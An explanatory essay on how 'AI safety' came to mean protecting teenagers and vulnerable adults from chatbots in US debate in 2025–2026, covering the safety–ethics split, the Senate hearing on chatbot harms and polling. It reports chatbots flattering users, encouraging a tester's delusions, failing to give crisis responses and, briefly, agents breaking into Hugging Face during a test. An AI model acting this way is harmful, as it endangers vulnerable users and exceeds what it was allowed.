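# How "AI safety" came to mean protecting children and users in public debate, 2025–2026

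## What did "AI safety" mean before 2025?

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Some people use the phrase narrowly, for work on catastrophic risk, which is the danger that AI causes mass death, human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Others use it for work on any harm AI does to anyone, including unfair loan decisions and faked photographs. In 2025 and 2026, pollsters, journalists and legislators in the United States increasingly used it for protecting teenagers and vulnerable adults from chatbots, which few people in the earlier debate over the term had in mind. Much of that concern was about companion chatbots, meaning those designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support.

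"AI safety" had no settled meaning before 2025. Researchers and officials had argued publicly about the term since at least 2023, and the disagreement had earlier origins.

### Accidents, extinction and "alignment"

The fear that machines will escape human control is much older than the term "AI safety". *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines were bringing "the dominance of the machine" nearer. A community formed around this fear only in the early 2000s. Its members drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations deserve great weight. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they built the community through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research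 papers and prize competitions.

A founding research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the community did not adopt the name "AI safety" until around 2015. By this account, the community chose it to try to make worry about extinction respectable by grouping it with problems like "making self-driving cars not crash".

The best-known early paper of the technical field fits this participant's memory well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harm from "poor design of real-world AI systems". Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to the dirt, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess. It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying things out, or bring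 habits from a factory floor that do damage in an office. It would also have to behave well with little supervision, since people cannot check everything it does.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" barely mentions superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that discussing extreme scenarios led to needless speculation, and that ordinary machine learning already raised enough problems to study. Near the end, they listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and economic policy as related problems. They called research on these urgent and promising, but left it to others. Even this deliberately moderate version of AI safety therefore excluded work on discrimination.

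"Alignment" is the most closely related term. Around the time that "safety" caught on, some of the same people began to say "AI alignment" for the more specific question of how to keep a superintelligent system from pursuing goals that conflict with those of its makers or humanity. The two words have since swapped connotations more than once. The former research director wrote in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had become more popular than "safety" and more specific to extinction. About five years later, a researcher told the former director, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff".

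### The ethics camp

A separate group of researchers had been studying AI's existing effects on people, such as bias in hiring and policing software, surveillance, the treatment of workers and the loss of privacy. They mostly called their field AI ethics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who spent a year at OpenAI working on safety, had once thought "ethics", "safety" and "alignment" were rough synonyms. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), he told students that ethics and alignment were "two communities that despise each other". In what he called a radical oversimplification, he described one side as worried that present systems were racist and would enrich greedy companies, and the other as worried that a future system would kill everyone. He said the ethics people were almost all on the political left, while the alignment people were often centrists or libertarians.

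In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 percent of collaborations were within one field, and 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two. The classification is rough because it depends on two hand-made lists of keywords. It also puts 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers in a mixed category, so the separation seems real but less complete than Aaronson's joke implies.

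The camps disagreed above all about how likely AI is to slip out of human control. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) identified this as one of the root differences, and said that many of the arguments over money and urgency followed from it. They also found much common ground, including distrust of technology companies' promises and support for many of the same regulations. But they singled out "safety" as a loaded word. They argued that if it refers only to extinction, then a person whom the police wrongly suspect because of a biased system does not have a safety problem, which is absurd from that person's point of view.

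The disagreement reached the newspapers in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit long concerned with extinction, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures and an angry reply from researchers whose work it cited. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher formerly at Google, told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, 2023). She and her co-authors on a well-known critique of language models also answered the letter jointly. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), called the harms "real and present" and blamed the people and corporations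 that deploy the systems.

Two months later, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that its more than 350 signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Ethics researchers complained that all this took attention from people whom AI was already hurting. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, looked for the same complaint from safety researchers and found little of it. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) concluded that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. He also doubted that attention to safety had to reduce attention to ethics. One study he cites found that attention and resources for AI ethics grew over the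 rest of 2023, and in an experiment, people who had first encountered safety concerns became more willing to support work on ethics problems. Häggström calls this evidence inconclusive, and other developments in AI in 2023 may have contributed to the growth. The argument over attention later returned with the roles reversed.

### Harris in London

By that summer governments were taking up the term. Britain had put £100 million into a "Foundation Model Taskforce" and was planning an international summit on AI safety. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, objected that the technical research agenda was too narrow a basis for these efforts. They pointed out that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from their existing products.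 They wanted to keep the term but make the field "sociotechnical", so that it would study a model together with the society in which people use it.

The summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was about the misuse and loss of control of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. On November 1, the day before she joined the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. A White House official had told reporters that one goal of the speech was "Defining AI Safety", according to a pool report in the archive of the American Presidency Project (2023).

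Harris (2023), in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, began by granting that cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity's existence. She then suggested that AI can also be an existential threat to individuals, such as an elderly man who loses his health coverage to a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a father in prison because facial recognition picked out the wrong man. She proposed that AI safety had to address the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and "our most vulnerable populations". In the same speech she announced a United States AI Safety Institute.

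This wide reading of the term came from the vice president, along with a new agency. Many on the ethics side were pleased, but Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, was not. Two weeks later, in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) warned that civil-rights and labour concerns would lose force once officials treated them as "safety" issues.

Chen drew on a precedent from the 1940s, when the Truman administration promoted racial equality as a "right to safety", defined as freedom from lawless violence. He adopted the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's argument that this definition made lawful violence look legitimate. Reformers who had wanted to stop the violence ended up modernising police procedure, and the prisons grew. Chen feared that AI activists would similarly get audits, standards and reporting requirements, but would no longer be able to question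 whether companies should be collecting all that data or weakening workers' bargaining power at all.

### The dispute of March 2024

Four months later, people on the other side voiced the reverse of Chen's fear when the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, held a panel on what belonged under AI safety. Albergotti (2024) reported on the discussion around the panel in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, for the news site Semafor, and interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about extinction for longer than almost anyone.

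Yudkowsky wanted separate names for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and the project of getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans. He said they were different risks, and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. He also said that most people who work on AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they were trying to broaden every word for work against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said more mildly that people should name the specific concern they have, such as deepfakes.

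Partisanship was another worry. Google's Gemini model had recently produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black, and conservatives were mocking "woke AI". One person who had attended the panel told Albergotti that if "safety" came to include content moderation, the two might become synonyms, and that work against bioweapons would suffer by association.

Nelson replied that the term had always been broad. She said academic researchers and company trust and safety teams had done the founding work, and the British government had tried to narrow the term to the technical problems of future systems. Her claim about the history of the label seems weak. Albergotti and the former research director both trace the phrase to people concerned with catastrophe, and even Amodei and colleagues treated fairness as a related but separate subject. Her claim about the work is stronger, since people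 were trying to make algorithms safe for those subject to them long before Bletchley Park. Yudkowsky offered his suspicion as a guess, and Albergotti's article contains no evidence of a plan. Lazar and Nelson had argued openly for a wider meaning, and Harris had an obvious political reason to please both camps.

In her reply, Nelson credited Harris with a definition of AI safety that ran from "mental health issues involving our youth" to fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers, and added that all of these had some bipartisan support. The official transcript of Harris's London speech does not mention harm to children or mental health, so Nelson may have had the administration's wider policy in mind. Still, by March 2024 a prominent figure in American AI policy was already counting teenagers' mental health as an AI safety issue.

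"AI safety" took on more meanings in 2024. In June, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the phrase to "election integrity", which everybody supports but people define differently. Elon Musk, for example, was using it to mean fewer restrictions on what a model may say, on the theory that training a model to be polite teaches it to lie.

In September Wang compared two official texts. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination as a safety failure and called for independent audits. California's SB 1047, a bill that never became law, mainly aimed to prevent mass casualties and very large financial damage from certain powerful models. A model could satisfy either text and fail the other. Wang explained this by describing "AI safety" as a "boundary object", a sociologists' term for something that lets groups cooperate without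 agreeing on a definition. That fairly describes how Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI could address civil rights, job losses and biosecurity under one heading. Soon afterwards, philosophers such as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, took up the separate question of what "AI safety" *ought* to cover.

### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the British and American governments, which had each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, began to back away from the word "safety". At a summit in Paris the new US vice president, JD Vance, called for putting growth ahead of safety regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration in favour of "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. On February 14 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the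 AI Security Institute.

The UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that its renamed AI Security Institute would deal with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yudkowsky and Aguirre had asked for something similar, a separate name for the gravest risks, but the government chose a new word, "security", and dropped "safety".

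It is doubtful that much changed besides the name. Kyle said that the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Loss of control also remained a concern. In a written statement to Parliament ten days later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle still warned of risks that might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) treated the new ties to the Ministry of Defence as more important than the name, and argued that military use of frontier models would create its own security risks.

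"Security" was also imprecise. The experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) agreed that it meant protecting models from hackers and data theft, whereas Kyle chiefly meant protecting the country from people who use models. The experts disagreed about "safety", which for some meant that a self-driving car stops at red lights and for others included deepfakes and biased decisions.

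The British announcement did cover children. The institute's new criminal misuse team was to study how offenders use AI to make child sexual abuse images, and how to stop them. But the government's list did not include harm that a chatbot itself causes to a child, or to an adult in crisis, during an ordinary conversation.

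## How did harm to teenagers become the best-known danger of AI?

When Britain drew up that list, parents in Florida and Texas had already sued over what chatbots had said to their sons. The cases drew national coverage, but Congress and federal regulators did not seriously take up the subject until August and September 2025, when both did so within about five weeks. Torney (2025) later cited the two 2024 headlines below to the Senate in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, on behalf of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, apps and games for parents.

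- October 2024: Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *The New York Times* ran the headline "Can A.I. be blamed for a teen's suicide?"
- December 2024: NPR reported on a suit by a Texas mother, known as Jane Doe, against the same company, under a headline saying that a chatbot had "hinted a kid should kill his parents over screen time limits".
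- August 14, 2025: Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had let its chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children. A Meta spokesman said that such conversations never should have been allowed, according to Global News.
- August 26, 2025: Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025) presented the suit as the latest in "a series of high-profile cases".
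- September 11, 2025: The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into seven companies.
- September 16, 2025: Garcia, Doe and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee. Lima-Strong (2025), in *US Senate Hearing On 'Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots'*, called it lawmakers' first major hearing on safety concerns about chatbots.

The FTC's inquiry was milder than it sounded, because the agency used a power to order information for a study, with no specific law-enforcement purpose. Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI had to explain how they test chatbots for harm before and after release, and how they make money from users' engagement. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called both "protecting kids online" and innovation top priorities. Press coverage was less restrained. *FTC launches inquiry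 into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* (Ortutay, 2025) appeared in *Fortune* the day after the inquiry opened, and two days later Nolan (2025) wrote in the same magazine that regulators were "scrambling to keep up".

### Parents at the witness table

Nobody at the hearing spoke for the companies. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired it, had asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to come or send someone, but no one from Meta came. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), lists the witnesses as the three parents and two experts, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, who largely agreed with the parents.

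People worried about extinction have no witness like Garcia, who found her son in the bathroom minutes after his last message to a chatbot. The ethics side had real victims, but Harris did not name the father in prison or the man without health coverage in her London speech. Raine (2025), in written testimony, said that Adam "could be anyone's child" and that the family had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that such stories had brought "close to home" an issue that once seemed far away, and that it was one of the few subjects on which the committee's most conservative and most liberal members agreed. The Public's Radio's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*, an NPR story on the hearing, opened with the Raines going through their son's phone.

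It was also hard to blame the users. An adult who talks to a chatbot all night has arguably chosen to. When a child does, people usually suspect the parents, and senators made a point of defending them. Hawley had Doe confirm that she had set screen-time limits and used every parental control available to her. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called the idea that better parenting would have prevented the harm "bunk" and compared it to telling a driver whose car had defective brakes to be more careful. That left the companies to blame, and Hawley said their motive was "profit".

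The witnesses repeatedly insisted that the danger was already real. The Star had made the same point in the headline of an opinion piece on January 31, 2025, *Chatbots aren't just harmless fun. Artificial intelligence is already killing kids*. In 2023, ethics researchers had used this argument against people who warned that AI could cause extinction. At the hearing, the witnesses used it against Meta, whose spokesman had called the reported sexual chats with minors "hypothetical". The comparison with catastrophic risks came later, in January 2026, when the policy analyst Dean Ball opened his Hyperdimensional essay *On AI and Children* by observing that the first harms of language models to society were teenage suicides, rather than the bioattacks or autonomous cyberattacks that AI safety researchers had focused on.

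Raine made an accusation that would have been familiar to those researchers, that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to beat Google to market. He also asked "Low stakes for who?" in response to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who on the day Adam died had recommended releasing AI systems to learn from feedback "while the stakes are relatively low".

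### A coalition left over from social media

Many of the people at the hearing had been fighting social media companies for years. Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn had written the Kids Online Safety Act, which the Senate passed by 91 to 3 before it stalled in the House. Prinstein had testified to the full committee about social media in 2023. Two Meta whistleblowers had appeared the week before, and Hawley pointed out that they had sat in the same seats. The day before the hearing, Keesing and Sunderland (2025), who both worked on technology reform at the advocacy group Issue One, set out the issues on its behalf in *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. After the Reuters report, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey sent Zuckerberg a letter citing an earlier one about Meta's chatbots from September 2023, more than a year before Garcia sued.

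The wider public had heard the argument too. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blamed smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health, and the book helped persuade many politicians to act. Freeland Fisher writes in *When we look at our kids, we see ourselves* that the alarm over chatbots in 2025 "clearly drew" its energy from Haidt's success. That is an impression, and nobody mentioned Haidt by name at the hearing. But Prinstein drew the same lesson there as the book, saying that the country had failed to act decisively on social media, that children were suffering as a result, and that Congress should act now on AI.

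So when Congress took up chatbots, critics already had a company to blame, an explanation of the harm and a set of remedies. The company was often Meta, which Torney ranked with Character.AI as the worst. Critics argued that companies design products to hold children's attention, and their remedies included age checks, parental controls and the right to sue.

Ball thinks comparing chatbots to social media distorts more than it clarifies, because a social media feed shows people other people's posts, whereas a chatbot produces something only after the user types. That describes doing homework with ChatGPT fairly well. It fits less well with Common Sense Media's tests, in which Meta's chatbot brought suicide plans up again in later conversations without being prompted.

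### From teenagers to vulnerable adults

One of the earliest reported deaths was that of an adult, a Belgian man known as "Pierre" who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot for six weeks, according to the sceptical newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. American coverage nevertheless came to focus on teenagers, and concern about adults grew largely out of reports of delusion and dependence.

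Both problems involve sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong or in danger. OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that it had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, according to *Friend or Tool* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. When the company introduced the less warm GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that it partly restored the old model within a day. As for delusion, Torney described a test in which a tester posing as a user with symptoms of psychosis told ChatGPT about a council of gods who gave advice day and night. The chatbot responded enthusiastically, and when the tester complained that their mother didn't understand and only ChatGPT did, it said it was glad.

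The failure in these tests did not depend on the user's age, although the tests were part of a case about teenagers. Torney told the senators that such systems were "quite dangerous for users in general, but teens especially". Raine went further and called parental controls the bare minimum, because he did not want a chatbot to talk to a 20-year-old the way ChatGPT had talked to his son. His written statement refers to "millions of other vulnerable users". By October 2026, researchers were also using the term "vulnerable users" in the title of a crisis-response evaluation, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026).

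Freeland Fisher suspects the concern spread so easily because child safety has become a politically safe way for adults to discuss what AI might do to everyone. In her experience, advocates and industry leaders who start out discussing children's safety end up talking about their own trouble putting their phones down.

### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Senators and reporters went further than the research supported, as Prinstein, one of the expert witnesses, more or less acknowledged. When Senator Katie Britt asked about long-term effects, Prinstein replied that "we need desperately more research". In written testimony, Prinstein (2025) noted that several of the cited papers were preprints or preliminary data. Prinstein argued that Congress need not wait, because decades of work on child development show how much children depend on human relationships. This is a reasonable ground for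 worry, but it is an extrapolation, because nobody had yet followed a generation that grew up with chatbots.

The best evidence is about how the products behave. Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested chatbots with accounts that posed as teenagers. Even when the testers clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm, Meta's chatbot gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations, and *The Washington Post* corroborated many of the findings. OpenAI conceded that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, where "safety training may degrade", DW reported. *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix* (Sanford, 2025) reports that Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, concluded that children and teenagers should not use friend-like chatbots at all. The testers were looking for failures, so their results show how a product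 can go wrong but are weak evidence of how many children it hurts.

The cause of a particular death is harder to establish. Axios noted that ChatGPT had suggested a helpline to Adam Raine "again and again", and that he found a way around its safeguards. The judge in Garcia's case let most of the claims go ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), but that ruling did not decide whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Raine's family also cited Altman's estimate that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves, but some or most of those people might have died anyway.

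Speakers quoted statistics less accurately as the hearing went on. Common Sense Media had found that 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, counting ChatGPT as a companion when people used it for emotional support. In spoken testimony, Torney said that three in four teens "are already using" companions and that 37 percent of parents knew their children used AI. The 37 percent figure came from a different report, published in 2024, on generative AI in general. Britt later combined the two figures, saying that three out of four children used "this" and only 37 percent of parents were aware of it.

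Sceptics objected to drawing conclusions about children in general from terrible cases. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic* warned that grief and fear had distorted the evidence in earlier panics over technology. Ball supports some rules for minors, but thinks it is too broad to say that "AI is harmful for children" or that chatbots are causing a major decline in their mental health. He notes that the best-documented tragedies involve companion apps like Character.AI, or GPT-4o and other models of its generation.

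There is also some evidence that chatbots help young people. On a RAND podcast about young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice, a researcher said that users report finding it helpful and would probably stop if it were not. That inference is shaky because the same researcher observed that chatbots flatter people, and flattery also keeps people coming back. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and found comfort and rehearsal for real relationships, but also dependence and disrupted schoolwork. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt or grief, which weakens the case for Prinstein's proposal that chatbots frequently remind children they are not human. However, people who post on Reddit are not a representative sample.

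The evidence supports the claim that some products were unsafe for some teenagers, but it is too limited to show that chatbots have made children's mental health worse in general.

### Did anyone redefine "AI safety"?

The standard example of AI danger changed more clearly than the meaning of "AI safety". Nobody says "AI safety" in the transcript of the hearing, which lasted an hour and 42 minutes. Speakers constantly say "safety", but in phrases like "child safety" and "safety testing". Witnesses and senators compared chatbots to cars without seat belts and unsafe toys, and Blumenthal compared them to toasters. This language comes from consumer products and the earlier fight over social media, and little of it comes from the research field that Amodei and colleagues had described in 2016.

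The phrase "AI safety" does appear in the written record. Torney asked for mandatory reporting of "AI safety failures" in a written statement, but said "AI failures" when speaking. Prinstein complained in writing that "existing AI safety guidelines" contain little about the bonds that toddlers form with talking toys. Hawley also submitted a statement by Dawn Hawkins, a child-protection advocate whose job title was "Director of AI Safety and Digital Dignity". None of the three writers explained the usage, so they presumably expected senators to find it natural.

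Outside Congress, MedBound Times, a minor medical news site, wrote in *Did ChatGPT Push a Teen to Suicide* that the Raine suit raised "urgent questions about AI safety". In February 2026 the technology writer Anil Dash published *How did we end up threatening our kids' lives with AI*, a post about chatbots and children's deaths, and tagged it "ai" and "safety".

Officials mostly used terms other than "AI safety". The FTC wrote of "the safety of their chatbots", and a bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to the industry in August 2025 about "child safety". Insurance Journal's headline *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025) referred only to "safety". In January 2026, Ball still used "AI safety researchers" for the people who study bioweapons and cyberattacks, and called the newer subject "AI child safety".

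These examples show that some people used "AI safety" for harm to children by September 2025, but not how many did or whether the usage was spreading. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) comes closest to a systematic study of the coverage, and lists "AI safety" among its keywords beside "psychosis" and "adolescent mental health". But it reviews only stories of psychiatric harm, so it cannot show whether they outnumbered stories about extinction or lost jobs. Not everyone thought the subject was getting much attention. Dash complained that "very few have even noticed" what chatbots were doing to children.

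Blumenthal and Hawley had already worked on a broad framework for overseeing AI because of its "whole range of dangers and risks". Blumenthal told the parents that the framework might cover their cases, but that what they described demanded action "on its own as a separate issue".

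## What do polls show that people want from AI safety?

Voters were worried about children and chatbots before Congress took much interest. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, polled more than 2,000 registered voters in February 2025, six months before the Raines sued OpenAI. MacKenzie's *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds* reports that 79 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI's effect on younger generations. About 82 percent agreed with barring under-16s from chatbots designed for romantic or erotic relationships, most of them strongly.

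Later polls on children mostly had similar results. But large majorities also want rules for the most powerful AI models, and in September 2026 most Americans polled said they saw some danger of AI ending humanity. It is much harder to tell whether people care more about children's safety or the dangers of powerful AI, because pollsters have rarely asked about both in the same terms.

### Children against what?

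The most lopsided result on children comes from a 2025 survey of 2,000 voting-age Americans by the polling company YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life. The pollsters asked whether Congress should give higher priority to stopping states from making AI laws "that could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or to passing rules to shield children from "AI-related harms such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". According to the institute's *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, 90 percent of respondents and 89 percent of Trump supporters chose protecting children.

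The 90 percent result is unsurprising, because few people will put industry growth ahead of preventing child suicide. The two options are also compatible, since Congress could pass one national law that protects children and overrides state laws. Catastrophic risk was not an option in the poll, so the result does not show that voters rank protecting children above it.

Public support for such rules may not depend on mentioning children. In the same survey, 90 percent also agreed that AI companies should have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do for patients and clients. That question mentioned neither children nor suicide.

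Support for government protection of children can depend heavily on the alternative a poll offers. It looks like a consensus when the alternative is helping the industry, but like a minority view when the alternative is parental responsibility. In July 2026, the centre-left think tank Third Way and the polling firm GBAO surveyed 1,000 registered voters. Whittaker (2026), in *Proceed with Caution*, reports that 52 percent thought parents should be primarily responsible for keeping their children safe online, while 37 percent thought the government should set basic child-safety standards. Third Way asked about the internet in general, so the comparison with polls about AI is loose.

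Opinion on preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, also depends on how the question is worded. In the Institute for Family Studies' poll, only about 10 percent put blocking state laws first. In Third Way's poll, 37 percent supported eliminating state laws that slow AI down, apparently counting weak support as well as strong. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) reported that nearly three in five likely voters opposed a moratorium on state AI regulation. Opposition to a ban on state laws was 81 percent when the question mentioned children's safety and privacy online, so the groups that campaigned on state laws had an obvious reason to mention children.

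ARI, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen all want stricter rules for AI companies, and poll sponsors choose the questions and the headline result. The same applies to polls from people who worry about catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, reported in 2025 that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if developed "without proper safeguards". Saying that proper safeguards are missing already suggests that harm is likely.

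Some sponsors do more than others to test support for their own position. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll on regulating advanced AI, the pollsters paired most proposals with the strongest objection to them and worded several questions in more than one way. The institute concluded that support for oversight held up across the versions.

University polls also find majority support for regulating AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 86 percent supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on a larger survey, of 5,154 adults in the summer of 2026, in which 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks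 and 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Rutgers figure is probably the better guide to how firm the demand is, because respondents could choose a reasonable alternative.

### Two safety standards in one poll

Third Way's poll is unusually useful because the pollsters asked the same voters about both kinds of safety in nearly the same words. The table shows the three proposals that the most voters strongly support. The middle column is the difference between Whittaker's two figures.

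| Proposal | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect victims of scams, deepfakes and other harmful AI content | 74% | 15% | 89% |
| Safety standards for chatbots used by children | 70% | 13% | 83% |
| Safety standards for the most powerful AI models | 58% | 26% | 84% |

Total support for the two safety standards was practically the same, at 83% and 84%, given a margin of error of about 3 points either way for a sample of 1,000. But the standards on powerful models had 12 points less strong support than those on children's chatbots, and twice as many people supported them only somewhat. Children's chatbots rank second by strong support and third by total support, and Whittaker uses both orders in the same memo.

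The first column is more useful to a politician choosing a campaign issue. The last column shows how many voters would object to a law on frontier models, which was at most 16 percent.

Support for the second kind of standard may have been weaker because voters care more about children. They may also find it easier to picture a child with a chatbot than "the most powerful AI models", and may not choose "strongly" when they are unsure what they are endorsing. The 84 percent does not measure how many people worry about catastrophe, because neither proposal, as Whittaker summarises them, specifies the harm to prevent. A voter who had read about Adam Raine could reasonably want standards for powerful models because ChatGPT runs on one.

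Whittaker draws a bolder conclusion from another part of the poll, that voters worry far more about tangible harm than "abstract" threats. Their biggest concern, ahead of the rising cost of living, was children and teenagers falling victim to online predators. The pace of AI development ranked in the bottom half of the list, and competition with China ranked last. But online predators are usually people, and parents feared them long before chatbots existed. Concern about the pace of AI development is also a poor measure of concern about extinction, and Whittaker reports no question about extinction.

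A YouGov survey in March 2026 provides a better comparison because the same people rated their concern about children and about human extinction on one scale. Some 79 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on children's development, and 41 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Both questions covered technology in general rather than AI specifically.

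### Did fear of catastrophe rise in 2026?

"Long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare," according to Our World in Data. One partial exception is YouGov's question about how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The available figures suggest that this fear was, if anything, fading by the end of 2024. In April 2023, 19 percent of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, or 46 percent together (YouGov 2023). YouGov found 43 percent that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36 percent for a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024.

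Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in summer 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, and stayed between 50 and 52 percent through June 2026.

News about AI changed that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In early September, a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon spread widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an "online panic" among people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown.

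Politico's poll, covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), began four days after the Axios article, and Quinnipiac published its results two weeks later. Both found much more alarm than a poll from late May and early June, which Jain (2026) reported for the magazine *The Argument* in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The table shows these results alongside YouGov's March survey.

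| Source | When and whom | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March 2026, US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | May 29–June 3, 3,008 registered voters | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| The Express Tribune, on Politico's poll | September 13–15, 2,064 adults | See at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
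| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30, US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The 27 and 73 percent figures, from four months apart, are not directly comparable, because people can be "concerned" about something they think improbable, and a "moderate risk" is well short of "likely". In Politico's poll, 17 percent called AI's destruction of humanity almost certain and 20 percent called the risk significant. Their combined 37 percent is more comparable to Jain's 27 percent, although the questions still differ.

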